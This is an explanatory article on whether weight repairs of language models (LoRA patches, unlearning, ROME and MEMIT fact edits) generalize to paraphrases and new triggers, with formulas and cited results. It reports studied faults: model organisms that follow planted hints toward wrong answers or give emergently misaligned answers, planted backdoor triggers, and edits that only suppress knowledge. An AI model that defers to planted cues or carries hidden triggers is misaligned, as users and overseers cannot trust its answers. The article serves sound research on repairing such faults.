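# Whether repairing one unwanted behavior in a model's weights carries over to untested triggers and paraphrases

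## What is a weight repair, and what would it mean for it to generalize?

A language model computes its answers from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A trained model sometimes has a specific fault, such as naming the wrong prime minister or copying whatever answer a user hints at. Training a new model to fix one fault is expensive, so developers usually change the existing weights instead. A *weight repair* is any change to a trained model's weights intended to stop one identified behavior or erase one body of knowledge.

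Developers build a repair from one set of prompts and check it on another, usually similar, set. Users then send prompts that are in neither set. Whether the repair works on those prompts depends on how it changed the model. It may have removed the cause of the fault, or it may block the fault only on prompts similar to the ones the developers used. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view of methods for making models forget. It conjectures that they stop the sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's internal states.

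In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) edited image classifiers for narrow purposes, such as recognizing vehicles on snowy streets, then tested them on both ordinary and corrupted images. Every editing method they tried tended to make the model less robust.

### The parts of a transformer that a repair can change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector, and the running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. *Activations* are all the intermediate numbers the model computes from a prompt, including the residual stream. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

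Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions: for each token it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a layer as

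$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Unrolling the equation turns the final vector into a plain sum: the initial token vectors plus the output of every attention and MLP block. This matters for repairs. A change to one block alters that block's term directly, and if several blocks contribute to a fault, the others may go on contributing.

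Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a vector in the residual stream along which activations differ when the concept is present. In a well-known example, pushing activations along a single direction makes a model refuse more often or less often. Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction may be only one of several structures that carry the concept.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer measures the model's error on each example and nudges the weights so as to reduce it. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. A cheaper alternative comes from the paper *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices beside them. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000. As *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out the method, a layer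 with weight matrix $W$ and input $x$ then outputs

$$y = Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W$ for good. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, the thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in $W$. A weight change of this form is a *low-rank patch*.

The form of the patch suggests one way it might fail to generalize. $BAx$ is a sum of $r$ terms $b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$, where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ is a column of $B$, so the patch affects an input only to the extent that $x$ points along one of the rows $a_i$. If a reworded prompt produces an activation at right angles to all of them, the layer responds exactly as it did before the repair. Paraphrases may well share the relevant direction, but we can only find out by experiment.

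### How developers compute a repair

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the faulty model and $\Delta$ the change a repair makes to them, so that the repaired model has weights $\theta' = \theta + \Delta$. Repair methods differ in how they produce $\Delta$ and in what data the developer must supply.

A closed-form edit solves for $\Delta$ with a formula. It treats one layer as a linear associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored value vector for each key vector, and computes the small update that makes one key return a new value. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods for editing facts, use this idea, which Brown and colleagues trace to work on image generators. The developer needs little more than the statement to change and its new ending.

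To remove a direction, the developer uses two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behavior and one that does not. The developer averages the activations over each set, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to a unit vector $v$. The developer then replaces each matrix $W$ that feeds the residual stream with $W - vv^\top W$, so that these matrices no longer add anything along $v$. This change also has low rank.

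*Unlearning* methods mostly train against a two-part objective. The *forget set* holds examples of what the model should lose, the *retain set* examples of what it should keep. The simplest version, gradient difference, minimizes

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}},$$

which drives up the model's error on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set.

Further training on good behavior needs worked examples if it is supervised, or prompts and a scoring rule if it uses reinforcement learning. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test repairs on it. When a planted hint above a multiple-choice question pointed to a wrong option, the model tended to pick that option. For the supervised repair, they paired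 1,000 hinted questions with sound reasoning and the true answer. For reinforcement learning, they sampled four responses per question and scored the true option +1 and the planted one −1. They also ran an unlearning repair, with 500 of the model organism's own hint-following examples as the forget set.

It was harder to find training data for their other model organism. Fine-tuning it on insecure code had made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. There was no hint or other cue for the data to target, so the team used general safety examples instead.

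Methods that don't change the weights are not weight repairs. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, classifies them as inference-time methods, which alter the input, the activations or the output while the model runs. Switching one off restores the original model.

### Two failure rates and the gap between them

A *trigger* is a feature of the input that sets off the unwanted behavior. If someone trained the behavior into the model so that it appears only with the trigger, the pair is a *backdoor*. Call $F(\theta, P)$ the share of prompts in a set $P$ on which the model with weights $\theta$ shows the fault; papers on backdoors call it the attack success rate, or ASR. Let $T$ be the tested prompts, meaning the ones behind the repair and fresh ones drawn the same way, and let $H$ be a held-out set that differs from $T$ in some stated respect. The *held-out gap* is

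$$G = F(\theta', H) - F(\theta', T).$$

A gap near zero usually means the repair works as well on $H$ as on $T$. It can also mean the repair works badly on both, or that the fault was never strong on $H$, so interpreting the gap also requires the two rates from before the repair.

Much depends on how $H$ differs from $T$. Suppose developers repaired a hint-following model using a line in which a Stanford professor vouches for option E. A *paraphrase* keeps the professor and the meaning but changes the words. A *new context* keeps the line but changes its surroundings, such as the question, the line's position in the prompt, or whether a long conversation comes first. A *new trigger of the same family* replaces the professor with a Nobel laureate, a different cue that still appeals to authority. A *new family* uses a cue that doesn't appeal to authority, such as grading code that accepts only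 E, placed above the question.

He and colleagues used four families of hint (grading code, metadata fields, claims of authority and system notes), with many templates in each. They tested on new questions, but with hints from the same four families. Their scores therefore measure how well a repair works in new contexts, but not how well it would work on a fifth kind of hint.

The boundary between families is partly a matter of choice. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three random words, and grouped them by what the trigger makes the model do, such as switching language or changing letter case. The French and German triggers therefore belong to the same family, though their words have nothing in common. A claim that a repair generalizes to new families means little unless it states the grouping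 rule. It also needs a control like the one Bouger and colleagues ran, in which they gave the backdoored model the same further training on text with no triggers. The backdoors survived. If they had faded, a weaker response to a trigger the repair didn't target could have been ordinary forgetting.

### Suppression, removal and the model that never had the fault

*Suppression* means that the behavior stops on tested inputs but the weights still contain what produces it. *Removal* means that the behavior is no easier to bring back than it would be to induce in a comparable model that never had it. Researchers usually measure this with a *relearning attack*, a small amount of further training on the unwanted behavior. They train both models on the same examples and compare how fast their failure rates rise. If the repaired model's rate rises faster, its weights still hold something that the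 other model's lack.

Testing the outputs more thoroughly is not enough. Barez and colleagues explain that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and that two models with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways. Psychologists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a model that cannot answer a test in the required format but may still assign the right completion a higher probability.

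Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two nearly agreed. Judged by behavior alone, this is close to the best result an unlearning method could achieve. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the repaired model learned it much faster than the oracle. Another model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Its imitation training was the same as the repaired model's and its outputs ended up nearly the same, so the difference must come from the starting weights. A similar experiment with arithmetic,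 in which multiplication and division were the skills to be removed, gave the same result.

Agreement on English and Korean text does not establish agreement on every possible input, but no test suite covers every input.

The clean model is easy to leave out of this comparison. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that recovery after some number of training steps proves little without a baseline for how fast a clean model would have learned the same material. A clean model also won't necessarily score zero. Before He and colleagues turned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, into a hint-follower, planted hints already flipped 26.1% of its correct answers to the planted option. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the field's supposed gold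 standard, retraining from scratch without the offending data. A model that never saw a copyrighted image of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like him.

The comparison can also favor the repair. For emergent misalignment, He and colleagues trained the original model and the repaired ones on the same insecure code. After 18,000 examples, the original gave misaligned answers 26.5% of the time and the model with the supervised repair did so 14.8% of the time, so that repair passes the relearning test. But the repair included 500 safety examples that the original model never saw, and those might slow the decline of any model, faulty or not. A fairer test would also train the original model on the repair data.

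### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model follows planted hints, and its developers repair it by supervised training on a single wording of the professor hint. They give the same training to a copy that never had the fault. The invented figures in the table show how often a hint changes a correct answer to the planted option.

| Test | Before repair | After repair | Clean copy |
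|---|---|---|---|
| Professor hint, wording used in the repair | 70% | 3% | 3% |
| Professor hint, reworded | 68% | 6% | 4% |
| Grading code instead of a professor | 71% | 48% | 7% |
| Original wording, after retraining on 50 hint-following examples | 72% | 55% | 14% |

The fall from 70% to 3% shows only that the repair works on the cases the developers targeted. The held-out gap is 3 points on reworded hints, so the repair covers at least these paraphrases. The gap is 45 points on grading code, where the rate was 71% before the repair, so the repair carried over only in part. A developer who reported only the result on the original wording would ship a model that still cheats on grading code about half the time.

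Retraining tests whether a repair removed the fault or only suppressed it, which is a separate question from whether the repair generalizes. After retraining on fifty bad examples, the repaired model reaches 55% and the clean copy 14%. That gap is evidence of suppression, and it would be even if the repair had generalized and the grading-code score had fallen to 7%. If both models had ended at 14%, the result would favor removal for the professor hint, but the grading-code score could still be 48%, because the model might handle the two kinds of hint separately.

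The real hint-follower behaved similarly. Supervised repair cut its rate of hint-following from 70.3% to 5.9%. Retraining on 500 hint-following examples raised the rate only to 7.5%, but retraining on 2,000 raised it to 35.5%. A relearning test that stopped at 500 examples would have made the repair look much more durable than it was.

### Facts, capabilities and dispositions

What counts as removal also depends on what the developer wants gone. A fact is the simplest target. Deeb and Roger use the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, which a model could not tell from 1949 by general reasoning. Let $Y$ be the year that the training data contained and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

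$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

that is, if the mutual information is zero and the weights give no clue to which year the model had learned. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could practically guess from other knowledge.

Capabilities, such as multiplying numbers or planning a chemical synthesis, rarely meet that condition. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps, so it could recover the capability even after a repair erased every listed fact. They think unlearning is best suited to deleting specific personal data. They also argue, though not from measurements, that a model's values emerge from its knowledge as a whole, so targeted removal cannot reliably correct them. Broad training can shift such tendencies, however, as when general safety examples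 cut the misalignment rate of the insecure-code model from 29.5% to 3.8%.

A disposition is a tendency to act in some way, such as flattering users or taking risks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who call these propensities, show why one cannot score them like capabilities. More of a capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with it: $\sigma(a(c - b))$, where $c$ is the capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. A disposition $s$ has to fall inside a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and the chance of success is proportional to

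$$\sigma(a(s - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - s)),$$

which falls off on both sides. Too little caution spoils a decision and so does too much.

A repair aimed at a disposition can therefore overshoot, and a failure rate that counts only the original fault will not detect this. In the hint-following tests of He and colleagues, the hint always points to a wrong option, in both the repair data and the evaluation. A model that had learned to avoid whatever option the hint names would have a 0% failure rate, but it would also reject a correct answer whenever a user suggested it.

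## How do ROME and MEMIT edit a fact, and which wordings can the edit reach?

A low-rank patch changes a layer's output only for inputs that have a component along the patch's rows. For the closed-form edits of ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT, we can calculate exactly how much of an edit a new wording receives at the edited layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME, and its follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022), introduced MEMIT. Both methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle", and make the model give a new object.

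### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Call the second of an MLP block's two matrices $W$, the vector that enters it the *key* $k$, and the output $Wk$ the *value*. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) Now suppose that training had the job of storing a list of pairs, with the keys as columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as columns of $V$. The best $W$ in the least-squares sense minimizes $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$ and therefore satisfies

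$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

This picture is a hypothesis about what $W$ ends up doing, since nobody trains a language model on such a list. It is useful because it turns editing into a least-squares problem with a known solution.

To find a layer worth editing, Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method they called *causal tracing*. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the clean run, they recorded every activation. On the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model often failed to predict "Seattle". On the third run, they corrupted the subject again but restored one recorded activation, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

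They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, predicted correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

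### How ROME computes the edit

ROME needs a key $k_*$ that represents the subject in whatever text it appears. The key at "Needle" depends on the words before it, so Meng, Bau and colleagues place the subject after short random texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that the model itself generates, read the key at the last subject token each time, and average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + \text{subject}).$$

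Their implementation uses 20 prefixes of five or ten tokens. Averaging over these prefixes helps a little, since the overall score on their benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without them.

The next job is to find a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. With all weights fixed, they replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

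$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

Here $o_*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt that gives the subject and relation, $P$ is the unchanged model's probability, and $P_z$ is the probability with $z$ substituted. The prompt $p'$ is the subject followed by "is a". The second term, weighted by a fixed $\beta$, measures how far substituting $z$ shifts the predictions after $p'$. It discourages a $z$ that produces the new answer by changing what kind of thing the subject is.

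Finally, they change $W$ by $\Delta$ so that the layer returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly, while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_\Delta \lVert (W+\Delta)K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $(W+\Delta)KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$, where the vector $\Lambda$ holds the multipliers for the constraint. Subtracting $WKK^\top = VK^\top$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The constraint requires $\Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$, which fixes $\Lambda$:

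$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

This is one column times one row, so it is called "rank-one". Nobody can observe the keys that training stored, but the formula needs only $C$, up to scale. Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processes Wikipedia text. $C$ is large along directions that keys often use, so multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the edit away from those directions to protect other facts.

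According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), ROME's original implementation departed from the formula by mixing the averaged key with the key from the plain prompt. This mismatch caused models to collapse after a series of edits, the survey reports. A corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout.

### The reach factor

Suppose another prompt produces the key $k'$ at the edited layer. The edit adds $\Delta k'$ to the layer's output, and the formula gives

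$$\Delta k' = s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k'^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit shifts the output along the same line for every input, and $s$ scales the shift. A prompt with $s = 1$ gets the full intended change, one with $s = 0$ gets none, and one with a negative $s$ gets a change in the opposite direction.

Take $k_* = (1,1)$ and $k' = (1,0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2, so $s = 0.5$. If $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is 1.25, so $s = 0.2$. The score drops because the two keys share only the first coordinate, which ordinary text uses heavily, and the edit gives it little weight. With the same $C$, a key of $(0,1)$ gets $s = 0.8$ even though it makes the same 45-degree angle with $k_*$, so the angle between two keys is only a rough guide to the edit's reach.

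The edit therefore reaches a paraphrase only to the extent that the paraphrase's key resembles the edited one, with resemblance weighted by $C^{-1}$. In GPT-style models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Gazi University has its main offices in" therefore have identical keys at the end of the name and receive identical changes. So does "Gazi University was founded in", which concerns a different fact. Only later computation, which combines the changed vector with the rest of the prompt, can distinguish these prompts, and it sometimes fails. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

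Words before the subject's name change the key, and a prompt that never names the subject may produce a very different key. An edit to Pierre Curie's field of work therefore may not affect a question about "the co-discoverer of polonium". Reversing a statement also changes its subject, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

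The same factor describes spillover onto other subjects. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Knowledge in Superposition* without considering paraphrases, and computed it for pairs of different subjects. Most values were close to zero, and they were closer in larger models. But "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" scored above 0.95 at the first layer of four models, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

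The reach factor covers only one layer. Later layers may amplify a partial change until the model gives the new answer, or they may restore the old one. The depth of the edit also matters. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They compared the subject's key in 500 original prompts with its key in rewordings of those prompts. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. In one of their two test sets, the edited model answered 92.5% of reworded questions correctly after an edit at layer 5, but only 31.7% after an edit at layer 20. Diverging keys would explain that drop, but the researchers measured plain cosine rather than $s$, and a late edit also leaves fewer layers to act on the new value.

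Researchers disagree about whether the benefits of weighting by $C^{-1}$ outweigh its drawbacks. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, edited several facts about the same subject jointly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The edited model gave the new facts when prompted with the original statement, but often not when asked a question or given an instruction. The keys for the three forms were similar, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92. Yet changing the form shifted the edit's output by 26.1 on average, more than the 23.3 of random noise that could be added to the edited value before the model lost the new answer. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix cut the shift to 17.4.

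Single-fact edits tolerated noise of 92.9, which suggests that they are much safer, but random noise is a lenient test. For a ROME edit, the shift is $(s-1)(v_* - Wk_*)$, which points directly back toward the old output when $s$ is below 1.

Liu and colleagues argue that editors can drop $C$ because keys for different subjects are already nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04 in their example. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in the last layer of two Llama models only after they applied the weighting. The two teams studied different models and layers, so the pattern may depend on both.

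### How MEMIT stores thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with each other when there are many. MEMIT computes a whole batch of edits together and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first uses gradient descent with random prefixes to find a residual-stream vector at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. Then, starting from the lowest layer, it updates each layer's $W$ to cover an equal share of the remaining difference from that vector. It recomputes the activations after each update because changing one layer alters the inputs of the next.

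Within a layer, let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts as columns and $M_1$ the values they should return. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs, which gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1.$$

$R$ is the error the current weights make on the new facts. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the two methods under one objective. ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT only requires the squared error to be small.

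The softer demand shortens the reach. For a batch of one fact with key $k_*$, let $q = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. Expanding the inverse shows that a prompt with key $k'$ receives the layer's assigned change multiplied by

$$s\,\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The second factor is always below 1, so even the edited prompt gets less than the full change. If $C_0$ is the identity and the keys are those used above, then $q = 2$, so the edited prompt gets two thirds of the change and $k' = (1,0)$ gets one third. Later layers can make up some of the shortfall, because each is edited to reduce the remaining difference. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that ROME generalized better than MEMIT when there were few edits, and they too attribute this to ROME's exact constraint.

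### The first scores on paraphrases

To test ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editors to insert. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, using the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Each record has two paraphrases and about ten *neighborhood* prompts, which repeat the question with related subjects whose answer should not change, such as other organizations based in Ankara. The efficacy and paraphrase scores are the share of prompts on which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighborhood score is the share on which the old answer is still more probable.

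| Editor and model | Edits | Efficacy, before → after | Paraphrase, before → after | Neighborhood, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 22.2 → 100.0 | 24.7 → 96.4 | 78.1 → 75.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 16.3 → 99.9 | 18.6 → 99.1 | 83.0 → 78.9 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 15.2 → 50.2 | 17.7 → 50.4 | 83.5 → 50.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 15.2 → 98.9 | 17.7 → 88.6 | 83.5 → 73.7 |
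| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 10,000 | 16.8 → 97.2 | 18.3 → 82.2 | 81.6 → 70.8 |

For single edits with ROME, the held-out gap on paraphrases is 3.6 points on GPT-2 XL and 0.8 on GPT-J. These were good results for 2022, and the test could expose a narrow repair. On GPT-J, fine-tuning that limits how far each weight may move scored 99.6 on the edited prompts but only 47.9 on paraphrases. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 96.6 on paraphrases, but its neighborhood score fell to 10.3 because it had spread the new answer to most prompts about neighboring subjects. ROME avoided both failures. Some of its effects went beyond rewordings of the edited fact. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond near the island.

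However, the scores are lenient because they compare only the new and old answers and ignore the size of the gap. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for edited prompts and 62.7 for paraphrases. zsRE, a question-answering set, requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction. On that set, after 10,000 edits, MEMIT scored 96.7 on the edited questions and 89.7 on rewordings.

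The paraphrases are also close to the edits. Meng, Bau and colleagues took them from ParaRel, a collection of hand-written templates for each relation, and filled in the same subject name. For Gazi University they are "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in". As argued above, words after the name cannot alter the key, so these prompts vary it only through the words before the name. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that CounterFact paraphrases also put unrelated text in front, although the sample record in the ROME paper has none. ROME already accounts for this kind of variation by averaging the key over random prefixes.

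CounterFact's paraphrase score therefore doesn't cover nicknames, descriptions, pronouns, translations and reversed statements, or harder tests such as inference from the new fact. Scores can differ widely between tests. After an edit at layer 20 of GPT-J, He, Chen and colleagues measured a paraphrase score of 73.0 on 100 CounterFact records, while the model correctly answered 31.7% and 28.1% of reworded questions in their two question sets. The question sets covered different facts, but their questions also had a different form from the edited statement, and the model had to produce the answer.

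*EngramEdit* (2026) still uses CounterFact's paraphrases, testing 4,000 of them after 2,000 sequential edits. The editor changes stored vectors for short word sequences, so an edit can carry over to a new wording that contains one of the same sequences. Its reach depends more explicitly on shared words than ROME's does.

### Does an edit work because it changes the place where the fact is stored?

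Meng, Bau and colleagues took ROME's success as support for causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects on average. They also fine-tuned attention weights to teach the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model then gave the new location on the original prompt but not on reworded ones.

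Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and then edited each one at several layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

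One reason for caution is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they report the same conclusion for paraphrase and neighborhood scores, for MEMIT and fine-tuning, and for other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. The tests used short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

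An edit can succeed in a layer that did not store the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit overrides what other layers contribute. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) propose a mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* An MLP's key has more dimensions than its output, so $W$ must map many directions in the key to zero. The key's component along such a direction may still differ between subjects. A rank-one edit can use that difference to make the layer produce a new output for one subject, which they call activating a "dormant" pathway. This requires the key to identify the subject.

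In GPT-2 XL, they found single directions in MLP activations that could switch the model's answer about a subject. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W$ maps to zero, and replacing the whole MLP activation barely changed the answer. They also showed that ROME edits across a wide range of middle layers are approximately equivalent to such interventions. This explains why editing can work in the wrong place, but it doesn't imply that causal tracing is wrong about where the information normally flows.

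*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extends the doubt from facts to behaviors. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that it changed the original cause of a behavior.

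If an edit overrides a fact, the old answer may survive elsewhere in the model. He, Chen and colleagues found the old answer among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases after editing. This is consistent with the edit overriding the fact but does not establish it, because they report no comparison with a model that never learned the fact.

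## Do edited facts stay edited under new contexts, inference and extraction?

If an edit overrides a fact without removing it, the old answer should come back under some conditions. A suggestive context might elicit it, the model might keep using it in its reasoning, or someone with access to the model's internals might extract it. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the edit. A developer updating the name of a prime minister needs the model to use the new name whenever it matters, but one deleting someone's phone number needs the number to be unrecoverable, which ROME's objective does not require.

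### Contexts that revive the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. For example, if an edit changes the president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, they put one of three prefixes before "The President of the United States is": a Wikipedia summary of Biden of up to three sentences, Biden's name repeated several times, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

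Let $f'$ be the edited model, $o$ the old answer, $o^*$ the new one, $a$ the prefix and $x$ the plain prompt. The two measures are

$$\mathrm{OM} = \mathbb{E}\,[f'(a \oplus x) = o], \qquad \mathrm{OP} = \mathbb{E}\,[P(o \mid a \oplus x) > P(o^* \mid a \oplus x)],$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. OM is the share of cases in which the model outputs the old answer, and OP the share in which the old answer is merely more probable than the new one. The table gives OM / OP in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on facts from CounterFact. MEND trains a separate network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight updates. PMET and AlphaEdit are later editors in the style of MEMIT.

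| Editor | Summary of old answer | Old answer repeated | Question naming old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 / 51.7 | 30.7 / 36.0 | 29.1 / 31.4 |
| MEND | 35.2 / 39.6 | 34.5 / 38.4 | 33.7 / 38.4 |
| ROME | 55.0 / 58.2 | 61.7 / 64.0 | 38.4 / 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 55.0 / 57.1 | 64.4 / 68.2 | 40.5 / 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 / 55.0 | 40.2 / 42.4 | 37.2 / 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 / 72.4 | 66.7 / 72.0 | 39.3 / 41.7 |
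| AlphaEdit | 72.5 / 73.6 | 68.2 / 72.0 | 34.5 / 35.7 |

ROME scored between 95% and 99% on ordinary paraphrases of these facts, so a paraphrase test gives no warning of the problem.

However, Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a prefix had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The rates therefore don't show how often edited facts revert in general, which remains unknown. PMET and AlphaEdit weren't used to select the cases, yet they have the highest rates for two of the prefixes, which suggests that different editors share the weakness.

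The prefixes also contain the answer they are meant to recover. Language models readily copy names from their context, so a model that had no information about Biden's presidency might still complete the sentence with "Joe Biden" after ten repetitions of the name. A fair control would repeat a name that is neither the original nor the edited answer and count how often the model gives it. Xie and colleagues report no such control.

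### Where the old answer enters the computation

To find out how the prefix works, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without it, then copied residual-stream vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time. Vectors copied at the last token of the subject changed the prediction mainly in earlier layers. Vectors copied at the last token of the prompt had a larger effect in later layers, where they made the old answer more probable than the new one.

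They also used the *logit lens*, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it already makes most likely. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer still ranked below it. The old answer overtook the new one at the end of the prompt, where certain attention blocks in late layers added it. The MLP blocks tended to lower its probability.

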